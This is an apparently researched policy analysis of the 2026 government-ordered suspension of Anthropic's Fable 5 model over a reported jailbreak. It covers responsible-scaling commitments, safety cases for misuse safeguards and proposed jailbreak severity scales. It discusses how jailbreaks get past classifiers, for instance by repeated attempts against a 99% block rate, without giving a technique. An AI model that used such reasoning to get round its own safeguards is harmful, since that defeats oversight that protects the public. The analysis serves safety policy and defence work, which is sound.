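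thezvi thought the government's technical claim was nonsense and still believed Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued the point. This was advice about dealing with a hostile administration, but there is a safety argument for it as well. The developer is the party with the most to lose from a pause, so it is badly placed to be the only judge of whether a reported break is minor.

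### What was the decision based on?

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own assessment of how dangerous it would be for the model to spread. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said it did not need their review.

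This seems at odds with Anthropic's report that the center judged even the original safeguards favourably. If CAISI already held that view on June 12, its assessment was an odd basis for an emergency order. But it may have formed that view only later, and strong safeguards can still have a gap. The government has not published the evaluation that Kessler described.

Amazon's part is also unclear. The company is one of Anthropic's largest investors, supplies much of its computing power and sells competing models. Some people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised only broad concerns about frontier models, but a White House official told WIRED that Jassy had called the treasury secretary about Fable 5's vulnerabilities. thezvi, who collected both reports, also cites an anonymous source saying that the White House had asked Amazon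 to test the model. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Two other explanations circulated. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not mentioned this when it discussed the jailbreak, and The Verge later traced the story to a brief incident some weeks earlier. The other explanation was political revenge. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, encouraged that suspicion by posting that "every passing day" proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The quarrel may well have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but a gloating post written afterward is weak evidence of why the Commerce Department acted.

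### The return

In mid-June it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. Sacks had asked for a patch. WIRED reported that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could circumvent, which no developer knows how to build. Willison (2026) quotes a similar Axios report, in which a source said that without perfect resistance to jailbreaks, the outcome might depend on an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

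The outcome was closest to what Sacks had asked for. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic could use it too. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Mayer Brown, the letter offered no such exemption for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of users more than it trusted the classifiers.

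The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve" it. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted.

The main technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remainder the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles new ones. Even the known technique could still work for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of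 succeeding at least once, though monitoring might catch them first.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The patch therefore did little to keep that ability away from attackers. It may still have been worthwhile if the gap could have given attackers access to more dangerous abilities that only Fable 5 has, but nobody had shown that it could.

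Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also worried that other American developers would make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid the same treatment.

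When it announced the return, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would report significant jailbreaks to officials quickly and let them test the fixes. It set aside staff and computing power for joint research, opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks that enable hacking, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The company presented these as its own commitments, some of which continued existing work. It is unclear from either side's announcement whether the government demanded any of them as a condition for lifting the controls.

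### What the outage cost

Some customers lost access to Fable 5 without warning. On the morning of June 13, Netlify, a web hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI models, reported that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a copy of Netlify's status notice. Subscribers to Anthropic's own plans were supposed to get Fable 5 at no extra cost from June 9 to June 22 as an introductory offer, but the suspension took away the last ten days. When the model returned, they got one week at no extra cost, for up to half of their usage limits.

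Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, made the most dramatic claim. It sued the government on June 23 and asked the court to strike down the order. In its complaint, reported in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that AI moves so fast that a company can never catch up after a suspension.

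Legion's account of the damage is hard to accept at face value. The company could have used Fable 5 for three days at most before losing it, and it still had access to Opus 4.8. Legion's competitors lost Fable 5 the same evening. Legion was also asking a court for urgent relief, so it had good reason to describe the damage in the strongest terms. The complaint is better evidence of how suddenly a company can lose a tool it has built into its work than of lasting harm to the business.

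The loss to security work is easier to believe. Mythos partners had been using the restricted models to find flaws in their own software before attackers did, and the order stopped them for at least two weeks. International partners waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access on June 30. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute also lost access. Its testers had been developing the most successful known attack on Fable 5's safeguards when the model launched, so the order interrupted the people best placed to find a worse jailbreak. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption and did not get it.

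The suspension came at a bad time for Anthropic. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and earlier in June it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that such orders could have a "chilling effect" on research and push foreign customers towards models from their own countries. Stamos told The Verge that companies were already signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States.

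After the order, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the pessimistic end of its forecast for Anthropic's value in 90 days at about $627 billion. That figure rose to around $720 billion once the controls were lifted, while the middle of the forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch estimated that the reversal undid half to three quarters of the damage at the pessimistic end. These are model estimates, not measured losses, but they suggest that the main financial cost was a greater risk of a bad outcome rather than a lower expected value.

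In its prospectus in the autumn, Anthropic warned that government actions could lead to lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also told investors that its views on safety could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

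### A fast withdrawal under orders

Anthropic announced the suspension about three and a half hours after the letter arrived, and by 10 pm it had withdrawn a product that it said reached hundreds of millions of people. A developer can evidently withdraw a model in an evening if the model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. The withdrawal was easier because Anthropic had an older model ready to take over much of the work.

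The episode is much weaker evidence that a developer would withdraw a model voluntarily. Anthropic apparently declined when officials first asked, and suspended the model only when legally ordered to. Its stated reason for declining was that the jailbreak was minor, so its refusal does not show what it would do about one it considered serious.

No one can say with confidence whether the shutdown prevented an attack. If Anthropic's tests captured everything the technique could do, customers and defenders lost the models for weeks over abilities that were freely available elsewhere. If the same gap in the safeguards also gave access to more of Mythos's abilities, the order may have closed it before criminals found it. An experiment like the one thezvi proposed, run while the model was offline, could have shown which was true.

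## Do companies' safety policies say what happens after a break?

In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to withdraw a model if the company could not protect it well enough. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, less than four months before it launched Fable 5. Even the old promise did not clearly cover safeguards that worked at launch and failed later.

These policies are voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve include rules on accountability and on how the company will update the policy. A company can therefore remove a promise to withdraw a model by changing its policy.

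### Anthropic's promise to "de-deploy"

Section 6.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set out what the company promised to do if a model needed the ASL-3 protections and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately. This version took effect in the month Claude Opus 4 went on sale. Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to set up, such as blocking some of the model's responses, handing a dangerous subject over to a less capable model, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, it would pick the one that changed customers' experience least.

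If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold, which for customers would have been a rollback. The original could return once it met the standard. The company thought interim measures were "unlikely" to fail and expected to need stronger restrictions only rarely. If it could not secure a model's weights against theft, it promised to go further and delete them.

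Other parts of the policy dealt with jailbreaks directly. Section 4.1 required jailbreaks to be repaired promptly, a condition Anthropic had to meet before releasing Opus 4. Anthropic said in a footnote that it had set no pass mark for red-teaming because the right one depended partly on how well it could monitor the system and respond to jailbreaks. Fast repair could therefore make up for weaker test results, but those results would no longer have been good enough if repair turned out to be slow.

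Section 4.3 required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. Section 7.1 required procedures for emergencies such as "severe jailbreaks", and exercises to practise them. The procedures included restricting access when nothing else would work.

None of these sections gave a repair deadline in days. The promise of corrective action within 30 days came from a separate report on the safeguards for Opus 4. In October 2024, Anthropic also published non-binding plans for responding to jailbreaks. If a patch was not ready immediately, the company would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the limits, and human reviewers would handle the difficult cases. The plans did not mention taking the model offline.

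### Did the promise cover safeguards that failed later?

Section 6.2 seems to be meant for delays in introducing safeguards. It applies when Anthropic cannot "implement" them immediately, and its measures last until they are in place. The obvious case is a model already on sale that turns out, on retesting, to be more dangerous than previously thought. This could happen because Anthropic tested existing models as well as new ones. The word "de-deploy" fits that case, so it doesn't show that the company had jailbreaks in mind. Jailbreaks also had their own provisions in sections 4.1 and 7.1, which suggests that section 6.2 was for something else.

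But there is a good case for a wider reading. Section 6.2 begins "In any scenario". The ASL-3 standard included repairing safeguards promptly, so a company that could not repair a serious jailbreak no longer met it, whatever it had shown at launch. Yearly re-approval also makes little sense unless the company can refuse it. In Section 4.3, Anthropic promised to restrict deployment if it could not make the required case for its safeguards, and a failed re-approval would presumably have met that condition.

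The wider reading seems better, but only for failures that last. Anthropic expected jailbreaks, and one that it patched within a week would not have broken the standard. If it had failed for months to fix a serious jailbreak, the required safeguards would not have been in place, and the company would have had a duty to its users to take interim measures and then withdraw the model. The policy did not specify when a slow repair became a failure. Anthropic would also have interpreted the policy itself, since it had agreed that its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive would resolve unintended ambiguities.

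Opus 4 raised a further difficulty because Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections for it before determining that they were necessary. Section 6.2 applied when the company had determined that a model required them, so after a break it couldn't fix, Anthropic might have argued that the section didn't cover Opus 4. That argument would have been weak, because the company had also promised to treat a model as dangerous whenever it couldn't show that the model was safely below the threshold, and it could no longer show this for Opus 4.

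### Version 1.0 and the escape clauses

Version 1.0 of the policy, from September 2023, was more specific in places. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for a safety emergency. Anthropic expected that a full withdrawal would usually be unnecessary. It promised to promptly fix any jailbreak that could enable catastrophic harm, and suggested doing so within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. For example, if attackers would need 60 days to turn a flaw into a catastrophe, the benchmark for fixing it would be 30 days.

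That benchmark would have made the policy much stricter about hacking than about biological weapons, since an attack on computers can take hours. But in version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and removed the benchmark.

Each of these versions also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. According to GovAI, version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge how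 high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

This exception also weakened the commitment to withdraw models. Anthropic had to withdraw a model only if it lacked the *required* safeguards. If a rival's carelessness let Anthropic lower the requirement, a model with broken safeguards could have met the lower requirement without any repair.

OpenAI has a similar clause with tighter conditions. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Karnofsky suggested in his 2024 paper that early commitments could include escape clauses. He worried that if only responsible companies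 kept their promises, they would fall behind those that made none.

### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and replaced almost all of the previous text. Anthropic said the change responded to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

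Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. GovAI found that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause but had not lowered any protection already in place.

Anthropic promised to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections against known types of biological and chemical weapons. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones it deployed, and it will keep using bug bounties and threat intelligence to look for jailbreaks. This is a real commitment, but its baseline is an earlier system. If attackers get better, Anthropic could keep its classifiers at the 2025 level, honour the promise and still offer less protection than before.

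The recommendation for the industry sets a better test, which is that a developer should make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Safeguards can meet this standard if jailbreaks work only now and then, or only until the next patch, but not if one works dependably for months. Anthropic expects to meet the standard continuously, but says it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting. Given how often testers have broken such safeguards, a guarantee would have been dishonest. But the company could have admitted this and still committed to responding when the safeguards fail, as it had done in 2025.

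The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July 8, contains no promise to de-deploy a model and no requirement to practise for severe jailbreaks. Anthropic has replaced the yearly re-approval with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that describes its models' dangers and protections and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

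| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action after launch? | A jailbreak, which the company must fix promptly; a yearly review of safeguards | A fall below the ASL-3 protections; a regular Risk Report |
| Does it name withdrawal? | Yes, if interim measures are inadequate | No, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" deployment to improve safety |
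| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases |
| Is there a deadline? | "Promptly", with no number of days | None for responding to a break |
| Must the public hear of a break? | No, only summaries of safety reports when a model launches | Not directly, but the company must report noteworthy changes in its protections |

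Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy, must approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because others already pose the same danger. Anthropic used this kind of argument to defend Fable 5 in June. The approval rule would not have delayed that defence, because it applies to a periodic report, and the company answered the government within hours.

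Suppose testers found a reliable universal jailbreak for the biology classifiers a week after a Risk Report came out. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would have to restore protections at least as strong as ASL-3. If it could not, it would have to "track and report" the deviation, generally in the next Risk Report, which might be six months away. It should also try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. The policy would allow Anthropic to withdraw the model in the meantime but would not require it. GovAI noted that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could no longer meet the commitments it had made regardless of what its rivals do.

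Anthropic still promises in an appendix to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

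These situations became less hypothetical in the autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the research threshold. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. But both situations also require good evidence about what rivals have or how safe they are, and rivals rarely share enough to provide it. A promise to *delay* deployment also applies more naturally to a launch than to a model already in use.

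Anthropic has revised the text four times since February:

- Version 3.1 (April 2) clarified that the company may pause for reasons the policy does not cover.
- Version 3.2 (April 29) gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report.
- Version 3.3 (May 26) changed the definition of the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and refined the rules on when to publish an extra risk analysis.
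- Version 3.4 (July 8) made five changes, mostly to the research threshold and to the handling of Risk Reports.

Under version 3.2, the trust could ask outsiders to examine Anthropic's account of a break. The company would give them the report with very few redactions and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. Version 3.4 took effect a week after Fable 5 came back on sale, and none of its changes concerned jailbreaks or withdrawals. On December 2, Anthropic still listed it as the current version.

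Anthropic has meanwhile put more effort into finding breaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company had met a goal of matching or exceeding its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers. This should help the company find more jailbreaks before attackers do. It also makes the missing rule more important, because Anthropic will more often be the first to know about a serious break and will have to decide for itself whether the model can stay on sale.

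### Hacking was outside the policy

This policy did not cover the safeguards at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed hacking among the capabilities that needed "ongoing assessment", but set no threshold and required no safeguards for it. The company said it would consult experts and consider giving different users different levels of access. Version 3.0 removed hacking altogether. Anthropic gave no reason, but GovAI guessed that the company had come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

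Version 3.3 of Anthropic's main safety policy was in force when Fable 5 launched on June 9. It covered two kinds of biological and chemical weapons work, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None of the changes Anthropic listed for that version or the two before it restored hacking to the policy. The policy therefore applied to the Fable 5 classifiers that blocked help with biological weapons but not to those that blocked help with hacking, even though hacking was the main reason Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from the public in April.

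The two can be reconciled, because Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A model could help criminals do billions of dollars of damage without coming close to that. But readers who knew Anthropic for publishing its conditions for releasing dangerous models could easily have assumed that those conditions covered the danger it talked about most.

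Anthropic's main policy does not treat hacking as a catastrophic risk, but a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, covers offensive hacking as well as weapons and loss of control. The framework, written to meet the company's legal obligations in California, describes tiers of capability, the company's approach to safeguards and how it responds to safety incidents. The hacking safeguards on Fable 5 probably came under this framework. In a proposal for legislation, Anthropic also lists offensive cyber operations among four catastrophic risks that developers should have to manage.

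The old withdrawal promise would probably not have applied in June even if it had covered hacking. In version 2.2, Anthropic measured harm relative to "other available tools", and the company's tests found that other models could do everything Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. If those tests were right, the safeguards still met the standard. Anthropic was also already passing Fable 5's blocked requests to a less capable model, which was one of the interim measures it had listed. The promise would have required withdrawal only if the jailbreak had led to abilities that other tools lacked and Anthropic had been unable to fix the jailbreak.

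### Was dropping the promise a mistake?

The objection to the rewrite is partly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The post also describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle, so thezvi paid less attention than usual to the exact wording, while still expecting the policy to have some influence on what the company does. If that is right, the policy is not much use for predicting what Anthropic would do after a serious break, which would depend on who was in charge and what they thought at the time.

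GovAI worried that, without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A public promise makes a danger harder for a company to ignore, because breaking the promise attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Keeping it also shows outsiders that the company thinks a risk is serious enough to give up revenue. Both points apply to withdrawals. If Anthropic had withdrawn a model under a published rule, customers and rivals would have learned that it considered the break dangerous. A sentence in a Risk Report months later would have much less effect.

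GovAI still came to view the rewrite fairly positively. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the escape clause already made the commitment conditional. In GovAI's view, a company that could not meet its own requirements could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. GovAI preferred the last option, because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

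The events of June make that argument less convincing. Anthropic had dropped the promise by then and still argued that the jailbreak added little risk. It may well have been right, but dropping the promise had not removed its incentive to argue this, which was to keep a valuable product on sale.

Another argument for the rewrite concerns honesty in testing. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very expensive protections or pause. A withdrawal clause could create the same problem with jailbreaks. If finding that the safeguards had failed meant losing a product, staff would feel pressure to call the failure narrow. Any rule that a company applies to itself has this problem, but an outside tester could make the finding instead.

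Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it mainly on practical grounds. According to GovAI, he stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken, said that the highest security standards were not currently achievable, and thought sufficient regulation unlikely. These points explain why Anthropic would not promise future protections it might be unable to build, but they are less relevant to a model already on sale. Anthropic can always stop serving a hosted model, and it could do so for a few weeks without stopping its safety research or the training of new models. The collective action argument becomes stronger only if the break can't be repaired, because Anthropic would then lose its best product indefinitely while its rivals kept theirs.

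GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have added commitments that were easy to meet and did not depend on anyone else, such as requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Anthropic could make similar commitments about broken safeguards without falling behind its competitors. For instance, it could promise to tell the board within a day of confirming a serious jailbreak, or to publish its reasons whenever it keeps a model on sale with a known weakness in its safeguards.

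### The other companies

GovAI also feared that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, since many had modelled them on Anthropic's original policy. Those developers' policies mostly cover the decision to release a model, and they differ in how much they commit the company to do after release.

Google DeepMind plans for changes after launch but leaves itself a lot of discretion. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes a process in which the company develops and tests safeguards, reviews a safety case before deployment, and may update both later if monitoring shows a need. An updated safety case could in principle conclude that the release is no longer justified. When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early-warning alert for hacking ability, without reaching the level that would require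 stronger safeguards, Google DeepMind tested more often and introduced protections sooner. However, the company was responding to the model's abilities, not to a broken safeguard.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk of severe harm. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI applied this test to GPT-5.5 after the UK institute broke the model's safeguards before launch. The same test makes sense after launch, and a serious jailbreak would be relevant evidence, but the people who had approved the release would still make the decision.

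In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would not release a model it judged high-risk until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level, and that it would stop developing a model whose risk was critical. At the time, Meta was best known for open-weight models, which it could not have recalled from people who had downloaded them.

Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, promised in its 2025 framework not to deploy models above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Microsoft went further that year, promising to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Read literally, that promise would cover a break that nobody could repair, although Microsoft would decide what counts as sufficient mitigation.

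Elon Musk's xAI wrote the clearest provision for an emergency. Its 2025 framework says the company may temporarily shut a system down completely if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe, and would restore it once it had a more targeted solution. This is close to what US officials wanted from Anthropic in June, but the condition is hard to meet. A company that believed, as Anthropic did, that a jailbreak gave attackers nothing new would have no reason to shut anything down under such a clause.

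## How serious must a break be before the release is no longer justified?

Most of these policies let the company decide whether a break is serious, and few explain how it should decide. In principle, a release stops being justified when a break raises the risk above the level the developer accepted and the developer can't bring it back down in time. Applying this principle is harder, because it requires estimating the risk and deciding how much is acceptable.

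### From red-teaming to a risk estimate

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model might be that capable but argues that safeguards keep its dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. A jailbreak can undo a control case, but it doesn't affect an inability case because that argument doesn't rely on safeguards.

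*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for an imaginary developer. The case's main claim is that the guarded model adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm, *T*, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000, who need more than two weeks of work to have any chance of causing large-scale harm.

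The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of such a project. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many answers each has obtained after a given amount of work. An answer that is less useful than an unguarded model's earns partial credit. Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds the delay each ban would have caused to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The result is a curve that relates effort to answers obtained.

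The developer then estimates how many attackers would make that effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker with an unguarded model needs 100 answers and 20 days to reach a 10% chance of success, and that half of all attackers would persist for 20 days. If getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days. If only one attacker in 20 would persist that long, the safeguards stop nine tenths of those who would otherwise have reached a 10% chance of success. A jailbreak that cuts the 60 days to two reduces the total to 22 days, and nearly all of the attackers who had been stopped would persist that long.

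In the general version, the yearly risk is *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is an attacker's chance of success after *t* days, and *f*(*t*) describes how long different attackers are willing to continue. With safeguards, attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk without the model.

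An estimate made at launch goes out of date as people find new jailbreaks, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that, before launch, developers plan regular reassessments and count the plan as part of the justification for release. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* goes further and describes a continuous estimate, which a jailbreak bounty could supply. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps working after launch, searches the internet for new techniques and may buy them on black markets. Each success changes the curve. If risk is forecast to rise above *T*, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

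### Which claim does a jailbreak damage?

When a red-teamer finds a faster way past the safeguards, the estimated risk rises. If it is still below the threshold *T*, the release remains justified, but by a smaller margin.

A jailbreak that the red team missed can change the risk estimate and also cast doubt on the reasoning behind it. The argument assumes that the testers are more skilled than the attackers and at least as motivated, so the tests overstate the risk. If an amateur gets through in an afternoon after professionals have failed for weeks, that assumption is probably wrong, and the developer has reason to distrust its other results. The Fable 5 bypass was not such a case, because researchers at Amazon found it.

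Leaving a serious vulnerability unfixed weakens the claim that the developer will correct dangers within a month. That claim is the main reason the release can be justified despite jailbreaks.

Clymer and colleagues designed their safety case to hold even if the safeguards failed completely for a while. They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the model behave as if it had no safeguards. The risk took three months to rise above *T* because attackers still needed a long time to finish their projects, so a month was enough for the developer to respond. By this reasoning, a release can remain justified for a time after someone finds a universal jailbreak.

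The three-month figure depends on example settings and some generous assumptions. One is that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although news of it could easily attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. The paper also says that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and describes such threats as an open problem. Many hacking threats are of this kind. So the most detailed public example of a safety case for safeguards offers little guidance on the danger that led to Fable 5's suspension.

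### The cost of each day

A cruder calculation works for both kinds of threat. The expected harm from a break is roughly

attackers who obtain the technique per day × days until repair × added chance of success × damage per success.

All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Narrow break, repaired in a day | Universal break, open for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who obtain the technique per day | 2 | 2 |
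| Days until repair | 1 | 30 |
| Added chance of success for each attacker | 0.01% | 1% |
| Damage per success | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected added harm | $20,000 | $600 million |

The expected harm from the universal break is 30,000 times greater, by a factor of 30 because the repair was slower and a factor of 1,000 because the jailbreak was more powerful. Even if the developer had repaired the universal break in a day, the expected harm would have been $20 million.

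Suppose the developer had said in advance that it would accept $50 million of expected added harm in a year. The universal break would cause that much expected harm in two and a half days. If a repair will take longer, the developer should restrict or withdraw the model until the repair is ready. The narrow break would take almost seven years to cause as much, so withdrawing a popular model over it would be unreasonable.

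The calculation assumes a constant flow of new attackers, but a public technique can spread quickly. If two attackers obtained it on the first day and the number of new attackers per day doubled every week, about 356 attackers would have it after 30 days, compared with 60 at a constant two per day. The calculation also assumes that every attacker immediately gets the full added chance of success. This is reasonable for hacking, but it overstates the harm from a short break when an attacker needs weeks of help to build a weapon.

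Showing that a break has exceeded *T* requires a number for *T*, but nobody knows the real numbers. In its 2025 report on the Opus 4 safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it could not base an estimate of the risk of AI-assisted weapons on solid statistics, so it set no numerical target. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but they warn that a developer who makes every assumption cautious will end up "crying wolf".

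### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks without such estimates. In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

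- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
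- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Anthropic describes the scale as roughly logarithmic, so adding the scores roughly amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, as the exposure calculation does. Adding scores can't reproduce multiplication by zero, so the draft has a separate rule for that case. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

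The assessor can raise the computed level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a flaw that will take a long time to patch, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes the overall risk much worse. Repair time, which multiplies the harm in the exposure calculation, therefore affects the level only if the assessor chooses to raise it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today adds no capability, because every scanner already detects it, so it is less severe even though the model does the same thing.

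### The CNAS axes

CNAS published its own four axes on June 26, four days before Anthropic first outlined the scale. The axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

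The two schemes cover similar ground, as a comparison with the exposure calculation shows:

| Part of the exposure calculation | Anthropic's scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per day | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Days until repair | No axis, but a possible reason to raise the level | No axis |
| Added chance of success | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization | Universality, depth, unlocks |
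| Damage per success | Part of capability gain | Unlocks |

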